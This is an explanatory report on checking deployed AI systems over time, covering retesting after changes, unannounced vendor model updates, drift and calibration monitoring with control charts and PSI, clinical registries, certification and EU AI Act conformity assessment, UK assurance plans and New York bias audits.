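R-BED requires staff to retest records that list no dependencies after any change larger than a patch. The rule does not cover incomplete lists, such as a record that names nine components out of ten. Srivastava reasonably treats a missing dependency as a defect in the record, but staff still have to find the omission.

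Staff can find missing dependencies by building the list from the running system instead of from memory. Software can log every component that handles a request, with its version, and staff can compare the log with the register. They can also change or switch off one component at a time in a test copy and see which results differ. Neither method will reveal dependencies outside the software, such as an experienced clerk who corrects the assistant's mistakes without telling anyone.

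An occasional full rerun is therefore worthwhile even for an organisation that normally relies on partial ones. If a check marked as unaffected in the register fails, and the failure isn't just chance, something is missing from the list. Srivastava suggests keeping part of the monitoring budget for random audits, and the same approach would suit reruns.

Another weakness is that R-BED's table never requires more than a review for a patch, so staff could completely rewrite a prompt in twenty small edits without a retest. Srivastava acknowledges this and leaves organisations to set their own limit on accumulated changes. A simple way to do this would be to compare the current prompt with the one used in the last full test, rather than with the previous version.

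The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. *Lessons from External Review* mentions the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty configuration update to security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff in a hurry might well have rated such an update as a patch. It would be safer to rate a change by the worst it could do, at least for components that many others rely on.

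### Vendors who do not announce changes

All these procedures begin when somebody notices a change. Lee and colleagues point out that organisations often build on language models that other companies maintain and may update without notice. Such an organisation cannot assume it is still using the configuration it tested.

The same problem could undermine change plans for medical devices, because a manufacturer that rents a language model may not control when its own product changes. The FDA raised the issue in an August 2026 discussion paper. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists updates to the underlying model among the features that may distinguish generative devices from others, and Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that monitoring may have to cover that model as well as the manufacturer's own.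 According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the manufacturer would remain responsible for showing that the device is safe even if the FDA held a file on the model. None of this is a rule yet, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper proposes no change of policy. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

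The simplest technical precaution is to request a dated version of the model, where the vendor offers one, instead of whichever version is newest. The shop should also log any version identifier returned with each answer. But vendors eventually withdraw old versions, and a provider might change how it runs a model, for instance by compressing it, without changing the model's name.

The shop can detect such changes by sending the model the same set of requests every day. Borderline requests are better for this than ordinary ones. If the assistant gets 2% of ordinary requests wrong, 200 of them produce about four errors a day. If the error rate doubled, the shop would see about eight, but it would see eight or more about one day in twenty even if nothing had changed. If the shop instead chose 200 requests on which the assistant approves a refund about half the time, the approval rate would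 typically vary by three or four percentage points from day to day, so a lasting shift of ten points would stand out within a few days. The shop should then rerun the other checks, because the shift would not show whether the model had become better or worse.

A contract can give the hospital earlier warning. The hospital could ask its supplier for notice of every change to the model, including changes by the supplier's own vendors, and for the right to stay on the old version until it has finished testing the new one. The notice could follow the FDA's advice on labelling by stating what changed, how the device now performs, and which data the manufacturer used to make and test the change.

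The notice period has to be long enough to rerun the checks and act on the results. In the earlier example, the hospital needed about 780 records to detect a rise in omitted allergies from 2% to 4%. If its pharmacists can score 100 drafts a day and have kept their scores for the old version, the test takes eight working days. Two weeks' notice would leave only two working days to deal with any problems, so a month is more realistic.

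A hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small shop that rents a model from a large developer probably has to accept the standard ones. Its best protection is to enforce its most important limits outside the model. If the vendor changes the model overnight, the assistant may start approving the wrong refunds, but the server will still reject any refund above the limit. The shop can also cap the assistant's total daily refunds, which limits the loss until staff notice the change.

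## Monitoring the system between reruns

Between reruns, the online shop's refund assistant can get worse because of unannounced changes, such as a new kind of fraud or an order system that has started losing records. Staff therefore watch the live system for signs of trouble. The earliest signs mostly show that something has changed, not whether the decisions are worse, so monitoring can prompt a test but can't replace one.

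### What staff can watch

The shop could monitor its assistant and its fraud screen with seven kinds of signal. The arrival times are illustrative.

| Signal | Example at the shop | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The mix of products in refund requests | At once |
| Missing data | The share of requests with no delivery record | At once |
| Delays | The time a delivery scan takes to reach the order system | At once |
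| Outputs | The share of requests the fraud screen flags | At once |
| Overrides | The share of proposed refunds that clerks reject | Within a day |
| Complaints | Customers who dispute a decision | Days to weeks |
| Outcomes | Requests that turn out to be fraudulent | Weeks to months |

Staff can track the first four without knowing whether any decision was right. They should also count cases where the system produces no output. In comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025) lists missing output, slow responses and breached performance limits among the reasons to examine a system more closely.

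Overrides and complaints are harder to interpret. If clerks override the assistant less often, it may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped checking its decisions. Customers complain when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund but rarely when it wrongly grants one, so a fall in complaints could mean that it is approving too many refunds.

Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they arrive after a label delay, the time between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem at banks. If a bank lends to 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over the next year, it expects five defaults but has to wait 12 months to count them. In the meantime, it checks whether its current customers still resemble those whose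 data it used to build the model.

### Control charts

Most of these signals go up and down by chance. A control chart helps staff tell ordinary variation from a change that needs explaining. Suppose clerks normally reject 5% of the refunds that the assistant proposes, or 20 out of 400 a week. The standard deviation of the weekly count is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. The simplest kind of chart, a Shewhart chart, has limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, which here are about 7 and 33. If nothing has changed, a count falls outside them about once in eight or nine years. A count below the lower limit may mean that the clerks have stopped checking.

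A Shewhart chart is slow to detect small, lasting changes because it treats each week separately. If the rejection rate rises to 7%, or 28 a week, the count takes seven weeks on average to cross the upper limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess across weeks. Each week, staff add the number of rejections above 24 to a running total, subtract any shortfall, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative. At 28 rejections a week, the total grows by about four a week. An alarm set to sound when the total passes 12 takes about four weeks on average, with roughly as few false alarms as the Shewhart chart.

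*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that a CUSUM chart must be reset to its initial value after each alarm. It judges a moving average weighted toward recent observations to be more convenient and about as effective. Staff can also chart a model's errors once outcomes arrive. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a CUSUM chart that shows whether and when a model's probabilities stopped matching observed frequencies.

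Alarm limits that suit one hospital may not suit another. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM chart on a measure of fairness between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. At one setting, the chart detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, but also raised 27 false alarms. The missed shifts and false alarms occurred almost entirely in different groups of patients. The researchers therefore recommend no default limit. Each hospital has to choose the rate of false alarms it can tolerate and set the limit using its own data from a stable period.

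### Measuring drift in the inputs

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its performance, or in the link between inputs and outcomes. For inputs, a common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current share of cases in each group with the share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *q* is a group's share in the reference period, *p* is its share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. Suppose the mix of products in the shop's refund requests changes:

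| Product | Reference period | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Electronics | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Other | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |

The PSI is 0.041. Increases and decreases can't cancel out, because when a group's share falls, both factors in its term are negative, so their product is positive.

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more requires action. Ba (2026) argues in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these limits have no statistical justification, because their error rates depend on the number of groups and cases. Ba takes a better test from earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo. It multiplies the PSI by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With three groups, a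 result above 5.99 would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

If the shop has 100 requests from each period, the result is 0.041 × 50, or about 2, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 from each period it is about 21, and the change is almost certainly real, even though it counts as little under the rule of thumb. It isn't necessarily important, though, because with very large samples even trivial differences pass a significance test, which is why du Pisanie and colleagues see some merit in rules of thumb. The shop should use the test to decide whether a change is real and the PSI to judge its size.

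Small daily batches can cause constant false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift on a public dataset about people's incomes. With an alarm limit of 0.2, the PSI gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. Ba's formula helps to explain this. With ten groups and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, for each input, and the dataset had 14 inputs. Another detection method, maximum mean discrepancy, gave few false alarms but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh later introduced.

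The PSI also fails when a group is empty in one period, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. Staff can merge small groups or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that Ba recommends because it works with empty groups.

Even a well-calculated PSI doesn't show why the inputs changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit record, every customer gains an enquiry, and many look riskier to the model even though their actual risk hasn't changed. Conversely, if fraudsters start to imitate honest customers more closely, the fraud screen may miss them while the mix of requests stays the same.

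### Four clinical systems that nobody changed

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The study excluded systems that staff had retrained or given new alert thresholds, so any decline came from changes in the systems' surroundings. The three figures for AUROC and calibration slope are from validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

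| System and prediction | Predictions | AUROC | Calibration slope | Usual label delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,240,000 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection | 410,000 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 96,000 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
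| D: adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 68,000 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, about 73% of patients given a risk of 80% would have the event, as would about 27% of those given a risk of 20%.

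In the first six months, System A ranked patients almost as well as before, but its probabilities were already unreliable. Staff who monitored only the AUROC would have seen a fall of 0.01 and probably done nothing. But the ward team reviewed patients whose predicted risk exceeded a fixed threshold, so poor calibration could change which patients they reviewed. System D is a reason to monitor both measures, because its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period while its calibration slope was still compatible with 1.

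Kopanitsa then looked for signals that varied with the calibration slope. In System A, when the share of missing inputs rose by one standard deviation, the slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower. The figures for B, C and D were 0.38, 0.24 and 0.21. Longer data delays also went with a lower slope in every system except C, where the link was unclear. For changes in patients' demographics, no figure exceeded 0.06, and all were compatible with zero.

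This is probably because missing and late data directly change the model's inputs. In Systems A and B, the gaps grew most in recent vital signs, laboratory results and notes that staff had not yet completed. If a patient's oxygen level has dropped but the reading hasn't reached the record, the model bases its prediction on older, healthier readings. The delay doesn't affect the patient's recorded age or sex. Demographics may also have mattered little because the mix of patients at one organisation changes slowly. They might matter more at a hospital that takes over a clinic in another town.

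*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides as a practical warning sign. However, in Systems A and B, the only ones with override data, Kopanitsa found no clear link between calibration and how staff responded to alerts.

Staff could see missing inputs and delays immediately, but System C's outcomes could take up to eight weeks to arrive. At its average rate, the system made roughly 7,000 to 10,000 predictions in that time. A fault could have affected all of them before staff had complete outcomes for even the first day, and staff would then have needed enough outcomes to distinguish the fault from chance.

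These findings are associations, and something else, such as a busier hospital, could have caused both the missing data and the poorer calibration. Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, which makes the results hard for others to check, and each system had only about two dozen monthly data points. The study supports monitoring missing data and delays, but a hospital can't take its alarm limits from it because it didn't test any to see how often their alarms would have been right.

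It also does not show how common such decline is. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs got worse over time, but cautions that this figure is not an estimate of the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

### When a successful intervention looks like a failure

Outcomes can mislead even when they arrive promptly. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of needing intensive care. Without the model's warning, 30 would be transferred there. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of the transfers, so only 15 patients go to intensive care. The model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates it to match these outcomes, similar patients will score 15% next year. They may then fall below the alert threshold and miss the early treatment that helped this year's patients.

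This could explain part of the decline Kopanitsa measured. The two systems that prompted staff to act, A with its list and B with its alerts, lost the most calibration. Both came to overestimate risk on average, as they would if early treatment worked. But A and B also depended most on recent readings, so missing data could explain the same pattern. Kopanitsa acknowledges that such feedback is possible but did not model it.

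A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients staff treated because of the model. It can also check calibration separately among patients who scored below the alert threshold, since the model prompted no extra treatment for them. Neither method shows what would have happened to the patients who received treatment if they had gone without it. Missing inputs and delays are less affected because staff can measure them before anyone acts on the prediction.

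### Shared registries and monitoring by one site

If a hospital's doctors start to disagree with its model's results more often, the hospital can't easily tell whether the cause is local. A registry that collects results from many sites can help. The best-known example is probably Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology runs for software that reads medical images. It covers uses such as detecting bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lungs and collapsed lungs.

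According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site submits to the registry the AI's results, the radiologists' reports with identifying details removed, patient demographics and technical data about the scans. A language model extracts the finding from each report, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding. The registry then calculates how often the AI and the reports agree. Stjepanovic's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) explains that each site receives monthly figures for each algorithm, alongside the national rate and its 95% confidence interval. If agreement falls, staff can trace the cases behind the fall within their own network.

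The comparison narrows down the cause. If agreement falls everywhere after an update, the vendor's software is the likely cause. If it falls at one hospital, staff should check that hospital's scanners, patients and procedures. *ARCH-AI + Assess-AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a drop after a scanner upgrade, which a site could find by filtering its results by scanner and software version.

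However, an AI result can be wrong even when the registry counts it as agreeing with the report. The language model can misread the report, which is why the College calls the model's findings "surrogate ground truth". The radiologist may also have seen the AI's incorrect result and accepted it.

A high overall agreement rate can also hide serious errors when the condition is rare, as with a judge that approves every draft summary. Suppose 5% of scans show bleeding, the reports are correct, and the AI detects 90% of the bleeds and clears 95% of the other scans. It agrees with the reports 94.75% of the time. If it starts to miss 30% of the bleeds instead of 10%, agreement falls only to 93.75%. A hospital should therefore track missed bleeds separately. In its comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology lists the miss rate for urgent findings as a key measure. The College also acknowledges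 that current methods cannot easily check risk scores or measurements that a radiologist would not normally verify.

Monitoring by a single site is faster and can cover more of the workflow. *State of the AI* describes a monitoring programme for radiology software developed in-house. IT staff receive automated alerts about technical failures every day, and staff report other problems through a ticket system. Each week the team reviews usage, failures and drift, partly with control charts. But a single site may have too few cases of a rare condition to notice a change, and it has no other sites to compare itself with.

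Local monitoring for missing data and delays works well alongside a registry for comparisons. Assess-AI's listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, plus a $500 registration fee for newcomers, so cost may not be the main obstacle for a radiology practice. Connecting the systems takes work, though, and Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported only four health systems fully live, with dozens more joining. The online shop has no obvious equivalent to the registry, since its competitors are unlikely to share their fraud figures.

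### What an alarm should lead to

Every chart adds work because staff must investigate its false alarms. A hospital that has ten AI systems and checks ten charts for each every week makes 5,200 checks a year. With limits at three standard deviations, it can expect about 14 false alarms a year, which would take seven working days to investigate at half a day each. A 5% significance test for each check would instead produce about 260 false alarms, which would take 130 days. Staff should therefore chart a few signals connected to serious hazards and leave the rest for routine review.

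Coombs and colleagues expect registry work to take the most staff time when a system goes live and when a scanner or model changes. They expect central dashboards to reduce manual auditing later, but give no figures for the reduction. Two of the three authors work for the College.

Staff should investigate each alarm, starting with the data feed because it is quick to check. Nirujan and colleagues found that drift tests often give little information about the cause, and that poorly explained alerts can contribute to alert fatigue. To address this, one study in their review mapped how the parts of a system influence one another, which helps staff trace a shift to its likely source. A simpler aid is a dated log of software updates, new forms and staffing changes to compare with the date of the alarm.

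Staff may need to restrict the system while they investigate. The shop could require a clerk to approve every refund, and the hospital could have a pharmacist check the allergies in each discharge summary. Kopanitsa argues for acting before outcomes confirm the problem. Acting early makes sense for steps that are easy to reverse, but switching off a useful model because of a false alarm could also harm patients.

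Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match recent outcomes. It suits a model that still ranks cases well but consistently overestimates or underestimates risk. It can't restore lost ranking ability, and it is the wrong response to a broken data feed, because the probabilities will be wrong again once somebody repairs the feed. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly treats retraining as an option after staff have found the cause, not as an automatic response to drift.

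Some alarms should lead staff to switch the system off immediately. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting both warning and stop thresholds in advance, and the American College of Radiology (2026) approved a practice guideline that includes defining stop rules. For the refund assistant, one payment above the limit would be a reasonable stop rule, since the server check should make it impossible. Someone on duty must have the authority to apply the rule at night and on weekends, and staff need to be able to do the work without the system.

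The American College of Radiology wants a further period of evaluation before full use resumes, to confirm that the system is stable. The hospital should also rerun the checks whose results the repair could have changed.

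## Standards, certification and who does the checking

Others can do some of this checking for the hospital. The supplier of the discharge tool may hold a certificate, a law may require an assessment before a product goes on sale, and the hospital can hire an outside firm to run tests. But these reduce the hospital's own work only if the assessor examined what the hospital is worried about.

### What a pass proves

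Standards for AI differ in what an assessor examines:

| Kind of standard | Example | What the assessor examines | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | The organisation has a process and follows it |
| Risk framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing, because organisations apply it themselves | There is no pass |
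| Product or test standard | ISO/IEC 24027, on measuring bias | One system's properties, measured by an agreed method | That version gave this result on these data |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier checks every year whether the organisation still follows its process.

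NIST's framework, also from 2023, is voluntary advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends measuring performance in conditions similar to the deployment setting, but sets no minimum standard for that performance. NIST doesn't certify organisations against the framework, so a supplier that calls itself compliant is giving its own opinion.

A test standard makes results easier to compare. The UK government cites, as an example, a British Standards Institution testing service that measures bias using the methods in ISO/IEC 24027. Two suppliers who use the same methods can compare their figures, but someone still has to choose the test data and decide how much bias is tolerable. Singapore's Starter Kit has a similar purpose for applications built on language models, and banks and vehicle makers have their own rules.

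### A certified supplier and a failing tool

Suppose the supplier of the discharge tool holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier's auditor read the supplier's risk assessment, which lists omitted allergies, and saw the results of tests at three hospitals. The auditor also confirmed that a named manager approves every release, and found everything in order.

At a fourth hospital, half of the allergies outside the dedicated field are in scanned letters. The tool handles these less well than typed notes, so it omits 3% of allergies overall, which is above the hospital's 2% limit. The supplier has followed all its procedures and the certificate remains valid. The auditor never saw a draft from this hospital, and the standard didn't require the auditor to see one.

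The certificate is still useful because a supplier with a working management system is more likely to track versions, report known faults and give notice of changes, all of which the hospital needs for its own reruns. The hospital should check the certificate's scope, which may cover only one office or product line, and ask for the hazard log and test results behind it.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

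The EU's AI Act regulates individual systems as well as the companies that make them. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components of medical devices. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Article 3* of the Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils these requirements. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is responsible for this assessment.

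*Article 43*, in the same European Commission edition, sets out who does the assessing:

- For hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider assesses its own system.
- For biometric systems, the provider may do so only if it has fully applied the official standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved for the purpose.
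- For medical devices and other regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law, which for many devices already involves a notified body. The assessor adds the AI Act's requirements to the list.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of a self-assessment, which ISO/IEC calls a first-party check. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as documented. A hiring tool can therefore carry the EU's official conformity mark even if no one outside the company has examined it. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to these uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

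Even an assessment by a notified body covers the product and its intended purpose, not each place that uses it. The Act gives deployers separate duties, including following the instructions, arranging human oversight and monitoring the system, but it doesn't require them to repeat the conformity assessment on their own data.

### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user simply keeps using the system. A substantial modification is a change made after a system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* mentions a new operating system or software architecture as possible examples. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented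 in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

The boundary is hard to locate in practice. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank on regulation, imagines a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. That is probably a substantial modification. CERRE also describes four changes for which the answer is less clear:

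- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

Whether a change requires reassessment depends largely on what the provider anticipated in its first assessment. A provider that describes its planned changes broadly may avoid reassessment later, but has more to demonstrate at the start. A lower cut-off changes who gets an interview, so the retailer should rerun the checks on the shortlist without waiting for lawyers to decide whether the law requires reassessment.

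CERRE's hospital example shows a bigger gap. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set alarm limits on the ward, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. A's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan agreed in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems with the old scores, so C may now raise its alarms too late even though nobody has changed it. The three vendors may not know about one another's products, but the hospital does, so it is best placed to record the dependencies and retest all three systems together.

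CERRE's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification. CERRE says its research is independent. The examples do not depend on CERRE's recommendations.

A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that wants to build a hiring tool on a general-purpose assistant should therefore read the assistant's terms first.

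### The dates that now apply

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They do not yet apply, because the omnibus is no longer a proposal. Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026 and, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports, it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The dates are now:

| Date | High-risk systems |
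|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Listed uses, such as hiring, education and access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for systems intended for public authorities |

The last of these comes from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It matters because other systems already on the market have no final deadline. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A retailer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the Act. The exemption ends when the provider significantly changes the design, which gives providers a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as minor. Buyers should ask to see the assessment rather than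 assume from the date that one exists.

The Commission had wanted the start of the rules to depend on whether the supporting standards were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

### One harmonised standard so far

Under the Act, a harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested, reviewed and listed in the Official Journal. A provider that applies one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without one, the provider must decide for itself what counts as, for example, adequate accuracy, and then justify that decision.

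The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 they decided to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public consultation on a draft goes well, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but early users may have to work with a text that has known faults.

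There are also concerns about who writes the standards and how openly. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about its role in reviewing the standards and about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman announced that the Commission had been asked to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because private bodies write the harmonised standards, and providers that follow them gain a legal advantage.

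The only harmonised standard under the EU AI Act so far is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is a management-system standard, so it supports a presumption of conformity about how a provider runs its work, not about whether a given tool is accurate or robust. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". Standards for the other requirements were still in development in October. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management*, for instance, went out for consultation in May 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a certificate against it brings no presumption of conformity under the Act.

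### Checking the certifiers

Anyone can issue a certificate, so buyers need a way to judge the certifier. Certification attests that an organisation or product meets a standard, and accreditation attests that the certifier is competent. If the discharge tool's supplier has an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certifier has audited the supplier and a national accreditation body has assessed the certifier.

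ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to all bodies that certify management systems, whether for quality, security or AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. Without these requirements, a certifier experienced in auditing factories could send auditors who know how to inspect records but can't tell whether an AI risk assessment makes sense.

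UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, reported in September 2025 that seven certifiers, including BSI and LRQA, had nearly completed accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more were in progress. As part of the process, UKAS staff watch the certifier's auditors at work, and they were doing this in the UK, the United States, China and India. These witnessed assessments are a real check on a certifier's competence to audit management systems. They do not show that the certifier is good at testing, which is the skill a hospital needs if it wants an outside firm to count omitted allergies.

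### The UK's plan for an assurance profession

The UK's roadmap of September 2025 aims to improve the firms that do this work. The government counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but admitted that the quality of their services is unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The government considered three ways to improve quality.

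Professionalisation means certifying or registering individual practitioners, who would have to meet professional standards as teachers and lawyers do. This would give buyers some evidence that a firm's staff are qualified, but it requires training courses and agreement on what the job involves.

Process certification would give a quality mark to a particular procedure, such as a bias audit, and make different firms' services more consistent. However, the government worries that certifying methods now would imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make the methods harder for firms to update. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, many firms opted out because of the cost, and approval took six months to a year on average, by which time an AI model could easily be out of date.

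Accreditation would assess whole assurance firms. These firms offer very different services, so it is hard to write requirements that suit them all, and few standards exist to accredit them against.

The government chose to start with professionalisation, which seems reasonable while the field's methods are still changing, since a skilled tester can adopt a better method more quickly than a committee can revise a certified one. But a tester's registration is weak evidence about the quality of any particular piece of work, because a well-qualified tester can still use the wrong test cases.

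A lack of skills is one of the main barriers. Research for the government with the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to understand risks, regulation, the sector and the effects on society as well as the technology. Firms mostly train their own staff, because relevant courses are expensive or of little practical use. A firm checking the hospital's system may know language models well but still need a pharmacist to explain what counts as an omitted allergy.

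Access to information is another barrier. Depending on the service, an assessor may need anything from a few documents to access to the model's inner workings. Companies withhold information because they fear exposing trade secrets, and sometimes because they do not know what the assessor needs. The government proposes guidelines on what to share, and points to trials of secure environments where assessors can examine a system without taking the data away.

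Two parts of the plan have since begun. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported in June that the government had launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for IT. Under the roadmap, the consortium is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assessors need in its first year. A scheme to certify or register practitioners could follow, possibly starting with auditors. BCS had already called for registration and offers a certificate in a related subject, so it may gain from the scheme it is helping to design.

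The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, is working on testing methods. Its new Centre for AI Measurement, part of an £11 million government fund for AI assurance, ran a call for evidence that closed on 9 October 2026. According to Crick, the Centre asked developers, assurance firms, buyers and regulators which tests they lack, what prevents progress and where public money would help. The answers will influence which testing problems the Centre takes on first. Deployers could give especially useful answers because they know which decisions they have had to make without adequate tests.

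### New York's yearly bias audits

New York City has already tried to make repeated checks compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, or face civil penalties.

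The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement. It may still have broken other laws against discrimination.

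An audit can also miss a problem at one employer. The city's rules let several employers pool their data, provided that any employer already using the tool contributes its own. In this invented example, a large employer and a small one share an audit:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
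| Pooled | 440 of 1,100 | 420 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

Both employers can publish the reassuring pooled figure, and the small employer may never learn that its shortlists contain half as many women as men.

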